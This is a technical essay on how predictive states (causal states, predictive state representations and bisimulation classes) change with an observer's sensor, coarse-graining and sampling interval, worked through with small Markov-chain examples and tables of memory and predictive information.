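# How predictive states depend on the observer's sensors, coarse-graining and time scale

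## What a predictive state is and where the sensor enters

A predictive state is a summary of an observer's past that keeps all the information relevant to future observations and drops the rest. Several fields arrived at the idea more or less separately, each with an exact definition and theorems to support it. Physicists who study complex systems use *causal states*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, use *predictive state representations*, or PSRs. Computer scientists who check whether two programs behave alike use *bisimulation*, which merges states that behave the same way.

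Defining a "state" as whatever an observer needs for prediction leaves open what is being predicted and from whose observations. Suppose two stations observe the same weather, but one logs only whether it rained and the other logs air pressure every minute. The best summary of the first log is a summary of wet and dry days, which need not match the best summary of the pressure readings.

### Why anyone wants a privileged state

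A modeller can divide a system into states in any way, and *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, by Crutchfield and Shalizi, shows that this freedom causes a problem for thermodynamic depth, a proposed measure of complexity. The physicists Lloyd and Pagels introduced the measure in 1988 and defined it as the uncertainty about the sequence of states that led a system to its current state, but they gave no rule for choosing the states. If the modeller puts everything into a single state, the depth is zero. Treating one state as n equally likely states increases the depth by an amount proportional to log n. By doing this repeatedly, the modeller can make the depth as large as desired without changing the system.

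Claims about preferences have the same weakness, because whether an agent prefers state A to state B depends on how the modeller divides up the states. If the modeller merges A and B, the preference disappears. If the modeller splits A in two, the agent may turn out to like one half more than B and the other half less. Watching the agent for longer won't necessarily help. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, studied partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a hidden state changes at random in response to an agent's actions and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. Armstrong proved that every POMDP has, for any finite number of turns, a deterministic counterpart in which the only uncertainty is about the starting state. No actions or observations let an agent tell the two models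 apart. Their hidden states are quite different, though, because the counterpart's starting state already contains the results of all the random events that can occur at each step in the original.

Prediction seems to offer a way to define states without arbitrary choices. A summary of the past is *sufficient* if adding the rest of the past would not improve any forecast. In the smallest sufficient summary, merging two states loses forecasting power, and splitting one gains nothing. A preference over these states therefore seems to be more than a preference over somebody's labels.

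### Microstates, sensors and histories

A *microstate* is a complete specification of the system, whether or not any observer can read it. A *sensor*, or observation channel, is the exact or noisy rule that turns what the system does into the symbols an observer receives. An exact sensor groups microstates that produce the same symbol into cells, which make up its *measurement partition*.

*Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) gives the standard definition for comparing partitions. One partition *refines* another if each cell of the first lies inside some cell of the second, and the second is then a *coarsening* of the first. In a toy system with six microstates, numbered 1 to 6, a sensor that reads out the exact number refines a sensor that reads out only "odd" or "even". A third sensor reads out "low" for 1 to 3 and "high" for 4 to 6. The odd-even and low-high partitions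 are *incomparable* because neither refines the other. An observer who received both of these readings would have the cells {1, 3}, {2}, {5} and {4, 6}, which form the *common refinement* of the two partitions.

A *history* is the string of symbols that an observer has received so far. It contains no microstates. The difference matters because the word "partition" is applied to both. A sensor partitions the microstates, while causal states partition the histories, which exist only once there is a sensor to produce them.

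### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories h and h′ in the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for everything that might come next:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′), for every possible future.

One can group histories by their probabilities for the next symbol, then split those groups by the probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of this process, and there may be infinitely many of them. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an epsilon-machine. The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so an observer who knows the state once can follow it from then on.

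Suppose a system has two microstates, 0 and 1. At each tick it flips to the other one with probability 0.1, and a sensor reads the microstate exactly. The probabilities of future symbols depend only on the last symbol, so all histories that end in 0 share one set of future probabilities and all histories that end in 1 share another. These two groups of histories are the causal states. If the flip probability is 0.5 instead, the symbols are fair coin tosses, every history has the same future probabilities, and there is only one causal state. The system still has two microstates and the sensor still distinguishes them, but knowing the current microstate no longer helps predict future symbols.

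The sensor enters at the start of the definition, through the symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield begin with a countable set of symbols and define a process as a probability distribution over infinite strings of them, before defining histories, futures or causal states. Crutchfield and Shalizi are more explicit about the symbols' origin. The microscopic variables take continuous values, and a "finite-precision instrument" turns them into a finite set of readings. They also warn against confusing the complexity of a process with that of the apparatus that connects it to the data, and admit that this connection is "often obscure to the point of total darkness."

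Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ϵ-Machines*, start instead with a machine that generates symbols, in which the current state and symbol determine the next state and no two states give the same predictions. They prove that when the number of states is finite, this machine is the same as the one obtained by sorting histories. The result supports the definition, but they still take the machine's alphabet as given.

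### Why the causal states are minimal and unique

The central theorem of Shalizi and Crutchfield is that causal states predict as well as any summary of the past can, that no equally good summary is smaller, and that any equally good summary of the same size differs only in how its states are labeled. Size here means the entropy of the distribution over states, in bits.

Any partition of histories that predicts the future as well as the causal states do must refine them, meaning that each of its cells lies inside a single causal state. If a cell contained histories from two causal states, someone who knew only the cell would have to forecast with a weighted mixture of the two states' forecasts. The entropy of a mixture of different distributions is strictly greater than the weighted average of their entropies, so for futures of some length this forecaster would be more uncertain than someone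 who knew the causal state.

If the rival refines the causal states, then the rival's state always determines the causal state. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so the causal states have no more entropy than the rival's states and are therefore minimal. If the two entropies are equal, the causal state also determines the rival's state, so the two match one to one except on histories with probability zero.

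A rival to the causal states can predict worse or use more memory than it needs, and the chain that flips with probability 0.1 shows both failures. Grouping all histories together makes the next symbol a 50-50 guess, with 1 bit of uncertainty, whereas the causal states leave only 0.469 bits. Remembering the last two symbols instead of one gives forecasts that are exactly as good but takes more memory, because the four resulting cells have an entropy of about 1.469 bits, against 1 bit for the causal states.

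*Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) treats it as settled that a process has a unique minimal optimally predictive model. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, some of which affect what "the" state of a system could mean.

The theorem covers prediction of futures of every length. Two histories that give the same predictions for the next ten symbols but different ones after that belong to different causal states. An observer who only cares about the next ten symbols can merge them without predicting any worse, and so needs less memory. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that guessing the past from the future generally takes a different set of states from guessing the future from the past, even for fairly simple processes. Prediction may also be the wrong target, since Shalizi and Crutchfield concede that it is not hard to invent tasks where the best rule of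 behaviour makes no use of causal states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also list six assumptions about the data: exact knowledge of the probabilities, discrete symbols, discrete time, a single time series without spatial extent, statistics that do not change over time, and prediction from the process's own past with no outside information. They expect to be able to relax several of these. They regard the last as a merit, because a reader with two copies of a document could predict one almost perfectly by looking at the other without learning anything about the pattern in the text.

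Excluding outside sources of information seems reasonable for the study of patterns, but it also excludes a second sensor pointed at the same system. The uniqueness theorem therefore yields a unique set of causal states only for each *observed process*, meaning the stream of symbols from a particular sensor. Two sensors on one system produce two processes, each with its own causal states, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either set.

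### How much a state stores and how much it predicts

Three quantities describe a process and its causal states, and people often confuse them.

*Statistical complexity*, C, is the entropy of the distribution over causal states: C = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the states. It is the average amount of memory an observer needs to predict as well as possible. In the chain with flip probability 0.1, the two causal states are equally likely, so C is 1 bit.

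The *entropy rate*, h, is the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol when the observer knows the whole past, so no prediction method that uses only the sensor's record can reduce it. For the chain it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits per symbol.

*Predictive information*, E, which physicists also call excess entropy, is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For processes like this one, where the last R symbols determine the causal state and vice versa, Shalizi and Crutchfield give the relation C = E + R·h. Here R is 1, so E is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.531 bits.

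It may seem odd that the observer has to store a full bit to gain 0.531 bits of foresight. The reason is that E can equal C only if the future eventually reveals which causal state the process was in, and a noisy chain never quite does that. Other flip probabilities make the difference plainer:

| Flip probability | Causal states | C (bits) | h (bits per symbol) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
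| 0.5 (fair coin) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1 (strict alternation) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At 0.49, the chain is almost a fair coin and its past is almost useless for prediction. But the two kinds of history have slightly different futures, so exact prediction still requires a whole bit of memory. At 0.5 it requires none. Causal states depend on exact equality of probabilities, so an arbitrarily small change in the process can create or destroy one. This matters for anyone who wants to attach preferences to such states.

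All of these numbers are properties of the sequence of readings. If we replace the sensor with a broken one that always reads 0, C, h and E all become zero, even though the chain is the same.

### Predictive state representations

Causal states come from passive observation. In 2001 Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, worked out a predictive state for systems that an agent can also act on. Their basic unit is the *test*, a sequence of actions and observations such as "press the button, see a light, press again, see nothing". A test succeeds if those observations occur when the agent takes those actions, and its prediction after history h is

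p(t | h) = P(ht) / P(h),

where ht is the history followed by the test, and each P is the probability of the observations given the actions. A PSR is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests from which one can work out the prediction for every other test.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, a paper first published in 2004, gave the idea a cleaner footing. They write down an infinite matrix with one row for each history, one column for each test, and p(t | h) in each position. The rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is the *linear dimension* of the system. If the rank is k, then k independent columns are enough to rebuild all the others, and the tests that head those columns are *core tests*. Writing p(Q | h) for the vector of core-test predictions, every test t has a fixed weight vector m(t) such that

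p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · m(t).

After the agent takes action a and sees observation o, it updates its prediction for each core test q by dividing the old prediction for "a, o, then q" by the old prediction for "a, o".

The flipping chain has no actions, so its tests are just strings of future symbols. Part of its matrix looks like this:

| History ends in | Test 0 | Test 1 | Test 00 | Test 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
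| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The column for 00 is 0.9 times the column for 0, and the column for 01 is 0.1 times it. The column for every longer test is likewise a multiple of the column for 0 or 1, so the rank is 2 and the tests "0" and "1" can serve as core tests. The predictive state is then (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), the two causal states written as forecasts.

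The two constructions can give different counts, however. Littman and colleagues describe a system of five hidden states in a row. A "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. After a reset, the probability that another reset will give a 1 starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and to 0.375 after three or four, and continues to fall towards 0.2. Infinitely many histories therefore give different predictions, and no model based on a fixed number of recent steps can be exact. But five core tests suffice for a linear PSR. This fits their main theorem, that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP of the system has hidden states. Singh and colleagues add that a PSR can be strictly smaller, since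 some systems of linear dimension 3 have no exact model with finitely many hidden states.

A PSR and the causal states determine slightly different things. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) notes that a system has infinitely many sets of core tests, all of the same size. The choice of set changes the numbers in the PSR vector but not how many there are or which histories share a state, because two histories have the same PSR vector exactly when their rows in the matrix are the same.

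Littman and colleagues also start with the sensor. They begin with a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, without which there are no tests to predict. Singh and colleagues go further and insist that the matrix is the system itself, not a model of it. Taken literally, this means that an engineer who swaps the sensor has replaced one system with another, even if the world being observed hasn't changed. This definition is mathematically neat, but it assumes an answer to the question of whether the world has a single state independent of the sensor.

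### Bisimulation

Bisimulation doesn't start from histories. It starts from a model whose states are already on the table, and the aim is to merge those that behave alike. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state at random. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, another paper from 2004, state the condition that Givan, Dean and Greig had arrived at. States s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

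r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every class C,

where r is the reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability of landing somewhere in class C. Bisimulation proper is the largest relation that meets this condition, which gives the coarsest partition.

Repeated splitting can find the classes, even though the definition looks circular because the test for membership of a class refers to the classes themselves. The procedure starts with all states in one block and splits it wherever rewards differ. It then splits any block whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other block, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

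Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states, s, t, u and v, and a single action. If every state has reward zero, all four are bisimilar and the model reduces to one class. If v instead has a positive reward, however small, it forms its own class. Then s and t are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same probability of moving to v, and u is bisimilar to them only if that probability is zero. Changing one reward therefore changes the classes, even though the transitions stay the same. Ferns and colleagues think this criterion is too strict to be practical, much as with the chain at 0.49, and propose a distance between states instead of a yes-or-no answer.

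Which states are bisimilar depends heavily on the labels, which are given in advance. Without labels, all states are bisimilar, because they start in a single block and each moves into that block with probability 1, so the block never splits. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) give an algorithm that finds the coarsest stable refinement of any starting partition, so the result depends on the partition the modeller supplies. Rewards are only one option for the labels. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), if a model has further observables, bisimilar states must match on those as well.

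States that give an observer the same predictions are not always bisimilar. Suppose state s leads with equal chance to x or y, which look the same to the observer. State x always leads to a red light, and y to a green one. State s′ leads to z, which looks the same as x and y but leads to red or green with equal chance. The observer sees the same things with the same probabilities whether starting in s or s′. But x, y and z behave differently, so s and s′ are not bisimilar. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared bisimulation with equality of observation probabilities and found that the relation between them changes with the amount and kind of partial observability.

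The gap closes if the states are causal states. From a causal state, the next symbol always determines the next state, so a hidden fork like the one between x and y cannot arise. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues use this connection to link all three constructions in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), and argue that causal states amount to the coarsest bisimilar partition of an environment. They illustrate bisimulation with a robot that has to wash the dishes. The task depends on where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not on the wallpaper, so two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper count as the same state.

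The wallpaper would matter to a decorating robot, but the dishes might not. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to define states before preferences. If the labels are rewards, the agent's preferences are already part of the definition of its states, so we learn little from finding that it has preferences over those states. A modeller can avoid this circularity by using only observations as labels, but then the classes depend on what the robot's camera can detect.

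## How the states change with the sensor and the sampling interval

A new sensor or a different sampling interval can give an observer more predictive states, fewer, or the same number but different ones. Four systems small enough to work out by hand show how this happens. The results are arithmetic, so they hold whether or not predictive states are objective.

Causal states are groups of histories, and observers with different sensors have different histories, so we can't compare their causal states directly. Instead, we imagine a *joint observer* who receives the readings of both sensors. Each joint history contains one history for each of the two observers, so each observer's causal states divide up the joint histories. We can then ask whether one division refines the other.

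Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, instead compare the states as regions of microstates. A string of readings narrows down which microstate the system can be in, so each causal state corresponds to one such region. They also point out that different instruments sometimes divide the microstates identically. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume gives the same regions as measuring temperature and entropy. Changing the sensor therefore doesn't necessarily change the states, though it does in the examples below.

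### Two independent bits

Suppose a system consists of two bits, X and Y, that don't influence each other. At each tick X flips with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.3. The microstates, with X written first, are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and over a long run the system spends a quarter of its time in each. One observer's sensor reads X, and another's reads Y.

The X-observer's record is the flipping chain from before, so this observer has two causal states (the last reading was 0, or it was 1) and needs 1 bit of memory. The Y-observer also has two causal states and needs 1 bit, but that bit is less useful because Y flips more often. The X-observer puts joint histories ending in 00 and 01 in the same causal state, while the Y-observer separates them. For histories ending in 00 and 10, the reverse is true. Neither set of causal states refines the other, so they are incomparable. The joint observer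 has to remember the last reading of both X and Y, so it has four causal states and needs 2 bits.

Bisimulation gives the same result. If the labels are the values of X, the procedure starts with the blocks {00, 01} and {10, 11}. Every microstate has probability 0.1 of moving into the other block, so neither block splits. If the labels are the values of Y, the blocks are {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and again neither splits, so the two labelings group the four microstates differently.

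The example works out this neatly because its sensor meets a condition that many sensors fail. The microstates form a *Markov process*, meaning that the current microstate contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Merging microstates can destroy this property. It survives if all the microstates in a cell have the same probability of moving into each of the other cells, a condition that mathematicians call *strong lumpability*. (With a single action, this is the same as the bisimulation condition.) *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) works out the smallest case, in which a sensor merges states a and b of a three-state chain and leaves c alone. The condition is then that a and b have the same probability of moving to c.

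Rosas and colleagues call a coarse-grained record *informationally closed* if knowing the microstate would not improve any forecast of the record beyond what its own past allows. Strong lumpability guarantees closure. Both X and Y are closed, so closure does not pick out a single "real" level of description, though it is an attractive test for one because a closed level can be predicted without knowing the microstate. A third sensor, which reports only whether the two bits are equal, is also closed. Its reading changes when exactly one bit flips, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 from every microstate.

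| Sensor | Cells | Causal states | Memory (bits) | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 2 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Y | {00, 10}, {01, 11} | 2 | 1 | 0.119 |
| Equal or not | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | 2 | 1 | 0.075 |
| X and Y together | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 4 | 2 | 0.650 |

Any two of the three single-bit sensors are incomparable, and together they give the joint observer's four cells. The X-observer can predict the most, but predicts only X. All three two-state descriptions are equal in closure and memory, so a modeller would need some other reason to single one out.

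### A coin and its delayed copy

Observers can't always combine what they know by exchanging states. This worked in the first example, where the joint observer's state was the pair of individual states, but it doesn't work in a second system.

Let X be a fresh fair coin toss at each tick, and let Y repeat the previous value of X. The X-observer sees a sequence of fair coin tosses, and the Y-observer sees the same sequence one tick late. Each observer therefore has one causal state and needs 0 bits of memory, and neither can predict its next observation better than chance.

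The joint observer can predict 1 of the 2 bits in each new reading. If X is now 1, the next Y will be 1, while the next X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The current value of Y doesn't help predict either, so there are two joint causal states, one for each current value of X. These states are equally likely, so the joint observer needs to store 1 bit.

If the two observers each compress their records as far as the theory permits and then pool the results, they get a single pooled state, because each observer has only one. That state gives no information about the next Y. Pooling the raw readings would have worked, because the information about Y is in how the two records line up. Each observer was right to discard that information, since it doesn't help predict that observer's own record. To get the joint state, one has to apply the definition to the combined readings from the start. Brodu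 and Crutchfield (2021) set up their method this way in *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines*, where a single observation can be a list of time series from different sensors.

Rosas and colleagues write this system as a four-state chain and use it to separate how well a record's own past predicts it from whether the whole system's past predicts it better. A model that uses only the past of Y has one state and always gives 50-50 odds, while a model that uses the past of the whole system has two states and is always right. The record of Y is therefore not closed, even though no model that uses only Y's past can improve on the one-state model. The record's lack of memory also depends on how the system starts. Y is pure noise if the four microstates are equally likely at the start, but if the system starts in a known microstate, the next value of Y is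 already fixed.

Bisimulation distinguishes the two sensors, although the causal states don't. With labels from X, there are two classes, because the labels differ and every microstate has an even chance of moving into either class. With labels from Y, the starting block of microstates where Y is 0 splits, because some always lead to another 0 and the rest always lead to a 1. The other block splits in the same way, which leaves each of the four microstates in its own class. The Y-observer has only one causal state because it can't see the current value of X, which the model includes.

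### A hidden state that the symbols only hint at

A coarser sensor can make the observer's task far more complicated, although in both examples so far the better sensor gave the observer more states to track.

One example is a machine with two hidden states, A and B. From A, it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and moves to A, also with probability 1/2 each. The machine spends half its time in each state.

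An observer who sees both the symbols and the hidden state can predict from the current hidden state alone, so there are two causal states and the observer needs 1 bit.

An observer who sees only the symbols has to work out where the machine probably is. A 0 settles the matter, because the machine is always in A just after emitting one. Suppose n ones then follow. The machine may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B after the first of these ones, or the second, and so on up to the nth. That makes n + 1 possible paths, each with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and n of them end in B. The probability that the machine is now in B is therefore n/(n + 1). Since B emits a 0 half the time, the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is

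n / (2(n + 1)).

This starts at 0 and rises through 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5 towards 1/2 without reaching it. No two counts give the same forecast, so each count is its own causal state, and there are infinitely many.

*Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) gives general formulas for records of this kind, in which the intervals between events are drawn independently from one distribution. The event here is a 0 (a 1 in the paper), and the probability of finding the machine n ones after its last 0 is (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺². This distribution has an entropy of about 2.71 bits, so the symbol-observer has to store almost three times as much as the observer with the better sensor. By the same formulas, that memory provides only about 0.147 bits of predictive information and leaves an uncertainty of 0.678 bits about each new symbol. Someone who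 could see the hidden state would be uncertain by 0.5 bits about the same symbol.

Neither set of causal states determines the other, even though one sensor is strictly better than the other. A count of one or more is compatible with both A and B, and A is compatible with every count. So coarsening a sensor does not in general coarsen the predictive states. Rosas and colleagues make the same point with a three-state Markov chain that has two causal states when an observer sees it in full. If the observer can tell only whether the chain is in state a, one of the other two states becomes more and more likely the longer the chain has been out of a, and the number of causal states becomes infinite.

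In both cases the hidden state is Markov, but the symbols the sensor produces are not, because the next symbol depends on more than the last one. A model fitted using only the last symbol predicts the next symbol correctly on average but gets longer stretches wrong. For example, a quarter of the symbols are 0s and a 0 never follows a 0, so the fitted chance of a 0 after a 1 is 1/3. The model therefore puts the chance of a 0 two steps after another 0 at 1/3, but the true figure is 1/4.

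What counts as the smallest model of this record depends on what one is counting:

- If the aim is to generate symbols with the right statistics, two hidden states are enough, and one would be too few.
- If the aim is to predict from the symbols alone and the measure is the number of causal states, the smallest model is infinite.
- If the measure is the dimension of a predictive state representation, the answer is 2.

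The last answer follows because every forecast is a weighted average of the forecast from A and the forecast from B. The chances of the tests "0" and "1" therefore determine the chances of all the others. For instance, the chance that the next two symbols are both 1 is always 0.75 times the chance of a 1, minus 0.25 times the chance of a 0. Just after a 0, this gives 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0, or 0.75. The vector of core-test predictions has two entries, but it can take infinitely many values, one for each causal state.

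Marzen and Crutchfield describe the choice between the generating model and the predicting model as a matter of taste and intended use, apart from concerns such as overfitting. They add that one can't calculate quantities like the entropy rate directly from the two-state generator, since that would assume the observer knows the hidden state. This seems right, and it limits how far an argument for objectivity can rely on a model being minimal, because each measure has its own smallest model and the record doesn't determine which measure to use.

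This machine has only countably many causal states, because each 0 resets the observer's uncertainty. Brodu and Crutchfield note that when the current hidden state and symbol don't determine the next hidden state, the resulting process typically has uncountably many.

### Reading less often

The sampling interval is part of the sensor, so an observer who takes every second reading observes a different process from one who takes them all. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) distinguishes the *system timescale*, on which the causes operate, from the *measurement timescale*, on which the readings arrive.

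Suppose a system steps through three positions in a fixed cycle, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. An observer who reads the position at every step has three causal states, needs log₂ 3 or about 1.585 bits of memory, and predicts perfectly. An observer who reads every second step records 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2. This observer sees the cycle run backwards, but has the same number of states, needs the same amount of memory and also predicts perfectly. An observer who reads every third step records 1, 1, 1, 1 and has one state. An observer who reads every fourth step sees the cycle run forwards again.

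When the cycle is sampled at every third step, the record never changes within a single run, so there is nothing to remember. But the constant value depends on where the cycle started, and across many runs with different starts the records would be all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. Rosas and colleagues treat a constant like this as a non-trivial invariant, with one state for each value and no transitions between them, which gives three states and 1.585 bits of memory. The count of one state applies to an observer within one run, who already knows the value after the first reading.

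The reversal is *aliasing*, the effect that makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. The cycle makes a third of a turn per step, so if it is read every second step, it makes two thirds of a turn forwards between readings, which leaves it in the same place as a third of a turn backwards. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026) shows that, for noisy linear systems, the readings are sure to identify the rotation only if the system makes less than half a turn between them. Bhandari compared two systems whose speeds differed by a full turn per sampling interval and found that their statistics agreed to about fourteen decimal places, so more data would not have separated them. Speeding up a system while keeping the interval fixed also made its measured direction fade towards zero, although the underlying circulation grew.

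Taking readings at uneven intervals can sometimes reveal which way a wheel is turning. Suppose two wheels start in the same position, and one turns forwards by a third of a turn per step while the other turns backwards by a sixth. Their positions match at every second step, but after three steps they are half a turn apart. *Koopman Representations for Non-Vanishing Time Intervals* (2026) reports more generally that the ambiguity comes from the regular spacing of the readings and that irregular sampling removes the periodicity behind it. An observer can therefore recover the direction without taking readings more often on average, but needs to know when each reading took place.

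Noisy systems lose predictability more gradually. In the chain that flips with probability 0.1, the chance that the next symbol is 0 is 0.9 from one state and 0.1 from the other, a gap of 0.8. Each further step multiplies this gap by 0.8, so an observer who reads every k steps sees a chain with flip probability (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2.

| Steps between readings | Flip probability between readings | Memory (bits) | Predictive information (bits) |
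|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 1 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 1 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The gap never reaches zero, so the chain keeps two exact causal states at every sampling interval, as it did with a flip probability of 0.49. By an interval of ten steps, the 1 bit of memory barely improves prediction.

The chain stays this simple because the sensor reads the whole microstate. *GRACE-C* (2022) proves that if a system's next state depends only on its current state and every variable is measured, then each reading depends only on the previous one at any lower sampling rate. *Identifying Probability Localization Dynamics via Structured Stochastic Liftings* (2026) states that reading every k steps replaces the matrix of transition probabilities with its kth power. It also warns against comparing memory lengths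 across sampling intervals. A model that uses the last four weekly readings reaches back seven times as far as one that uses the last four daily readings.

This guarantee does not extend to partial sensors. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data* notes that skipping steps can make variables within a single reading appear to depend directly on each other. This can happen when something in an unrecorded step influenced both. Skipping steps can also remove dependencies. If the joint observer of the coin and its delayed copy reads only every second tick, each pair of readings contains two coin tosses that appear in no other pair. The observer's two states become one, and it loses its 1 bit of foresight.

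A Markov model fitted at one interval can also be inaccurate at others. *A Finite-Lag Markov Chain Model for Coarse-Graining Linear SDEs* (2026) builds a Markov chain for systems in which an observer follows only some of the variables. The chain matches the observed correlations at one time lag, which the modeller chooses, but underestimates the total correlation over longer lags. Different choices of lag give models in which the past matters for different lengths of time.

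The sampling interval alone also doesn't specify the sensor, because a weekly snapshot differs from a weekly total. Bhandari found that when several series are sampled at the same moments, the covariances of the snapshots contain no information about direction, however frequent the snapshots are, but the covariances of totals over an interval contain a little.

In the flipping chain, this choice determines whether the number of causal states is finite or infinite. A snapshot every two ticks gives two causal states. Now suppose the observer receives the sum of the last two symbols instead. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals the current microstate, but a sum of 1 could mean 0 then 1, or 1 then 0. After a sum of 0 followed by k sums of 1, the chance that the chain is now in 0 is (1 + (−0.8)ᵏ)/2. This is 0.1, 0.82 and 0.244 for k = 1, 2 and 3, and it is different for every k. The observer of sums therefore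 has infinitely many causal states, even though the system and the interval between readings are the same.

### Reading more often

If the states approached a limit as the readings became more frequent, that limit might serve as the true set. Marzen, DeWeese and Crutchfield (2015), in *Time Resolution Dependence of Information Measures for Spiking Neurons*, tested whether they do in mathematical models of neurons. A neuron emits brief electrical spikes, which researchers usually analyse by dividing time into bins and recording whether each bin contains a spike.

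In most of these models the intervals between spikes are independent, so prediction depends on the time since the last spike, measured in bins. Halving the bin width doubles the number of elapsed times an observer can distinguish, which adds about 1 bit to the memory needed for prediction. This memory, the statistical complexity, therefore grows without limit as the bins shrink, but predictive information usually levels off. For three settings of one model neuron, predictive information approached 0.75, 0.86 and 0.41 bits, and reached these values only when the bins had shrunk to hundreds of microseconds.

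Some processes behave differently. A neuron that is equally likely to fire at any moment has one causal state at every bin width. For a neuron that fires at regular intervals, memory and predictive information grow together. Marzen and colleagues argue that the rate of growth is informative about the process, which is a reasonable reply to anyone who sees the growth only as a defect in the method. Even so, the typical process has no finest set of states with finite complexity.

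They also compare spikes with the voltage across the neuron's membrane, which amounts to putting two sensors on one cell. The voltage record is far more predictable than the spike record. As the time steps shrink, the predictive information in the voltage record keeps growing, while that in the spike record levels off.

Observers with limited memory have a further reason to avoid very short intervals. *PhyxMamba*, a 2025 paper on a neural network of the same name that forecasts chaotic systems, reports a test on a standard model of atmospheric motion. The network always received 30 readings, but the spacing between them varied from about 1/150 to 1/6 of a Lyapunov time, the time scale on which small errors grow. Forecasts deteriorated sharply when the readings were widely spaced, because so much happened between them that a deterministic system looked like noise. Forecasts also got worse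 when the readings were very closely spaced, because 30 of them covered too short a stretch to show where the system was. The network did well across a broad middle range, so the test does not identify one correct interval, and the range depends on how many readings the forecaster can hold.

### Approximate states

Tracking exact causal states often takes more memory than an observer has or can put to good use. The symbol-observer of the machine with states A and B would need an unlimited counter. The observer who reads the flipping chain every twenty steps would need to store one bit to gain a ten-thousandth of a bit of predictive information. Such observers may prefer a smaller set of states that predicts almost as well.

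Limited data lead to the same demand. An observer who reads the chain every ten steps needs about 350 readings before the difference from a fair coin reaches two standard errors. Reading every twenty steps, the observer needs about 30,000, and every thirty, about 2.6 million. Until then, the observer has little reason to believe in two states instead of one. Shalizi and Moore point out that, under mild assumptions, some methods converge on the correct causal states with enough data. This answers the worry about noise, but no observer has unlimited data, so Brodu and Crutchfield aim to recover an approximate set. Marzen and colleagues observe that the available algorithms could infer only finite models of the neurons, even though the exact models were infinite.

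The machine with states A and B shows what an observer loses by approximating. Suppose the observer counts the ones since the last 0 only up to some cap and treats all longer runs alike.

| Cap on the count | States | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 1 | 0 | 0.8113 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.6887 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6800 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.977 | 0.6784 |
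| None | infinitely many | 2.711 | 0.6779 |

Two states capture most of what can be predicted, and four do almost as well as infinitely many. Marzen and Crutchfield also conclude that a finite-memory model can approximate this process well.

But the table doesn't determine how many states to keep. An observer who accepts a loss of 0.02 bits per symbol needs two states, one who accepts 0.01 needs three, and one who accepts 0.001 needs four. The number of states also depends on the tolerance when the sampling interval varies. If the tolerance is 0.01 bits per reading, ignoring the past loses too much at nine steps (0.013 bits) but not at ten (0.008 bits). The flipping chain therefore goes from two approximate states to one, although nothing about the chain changes abruptly between those intervals.

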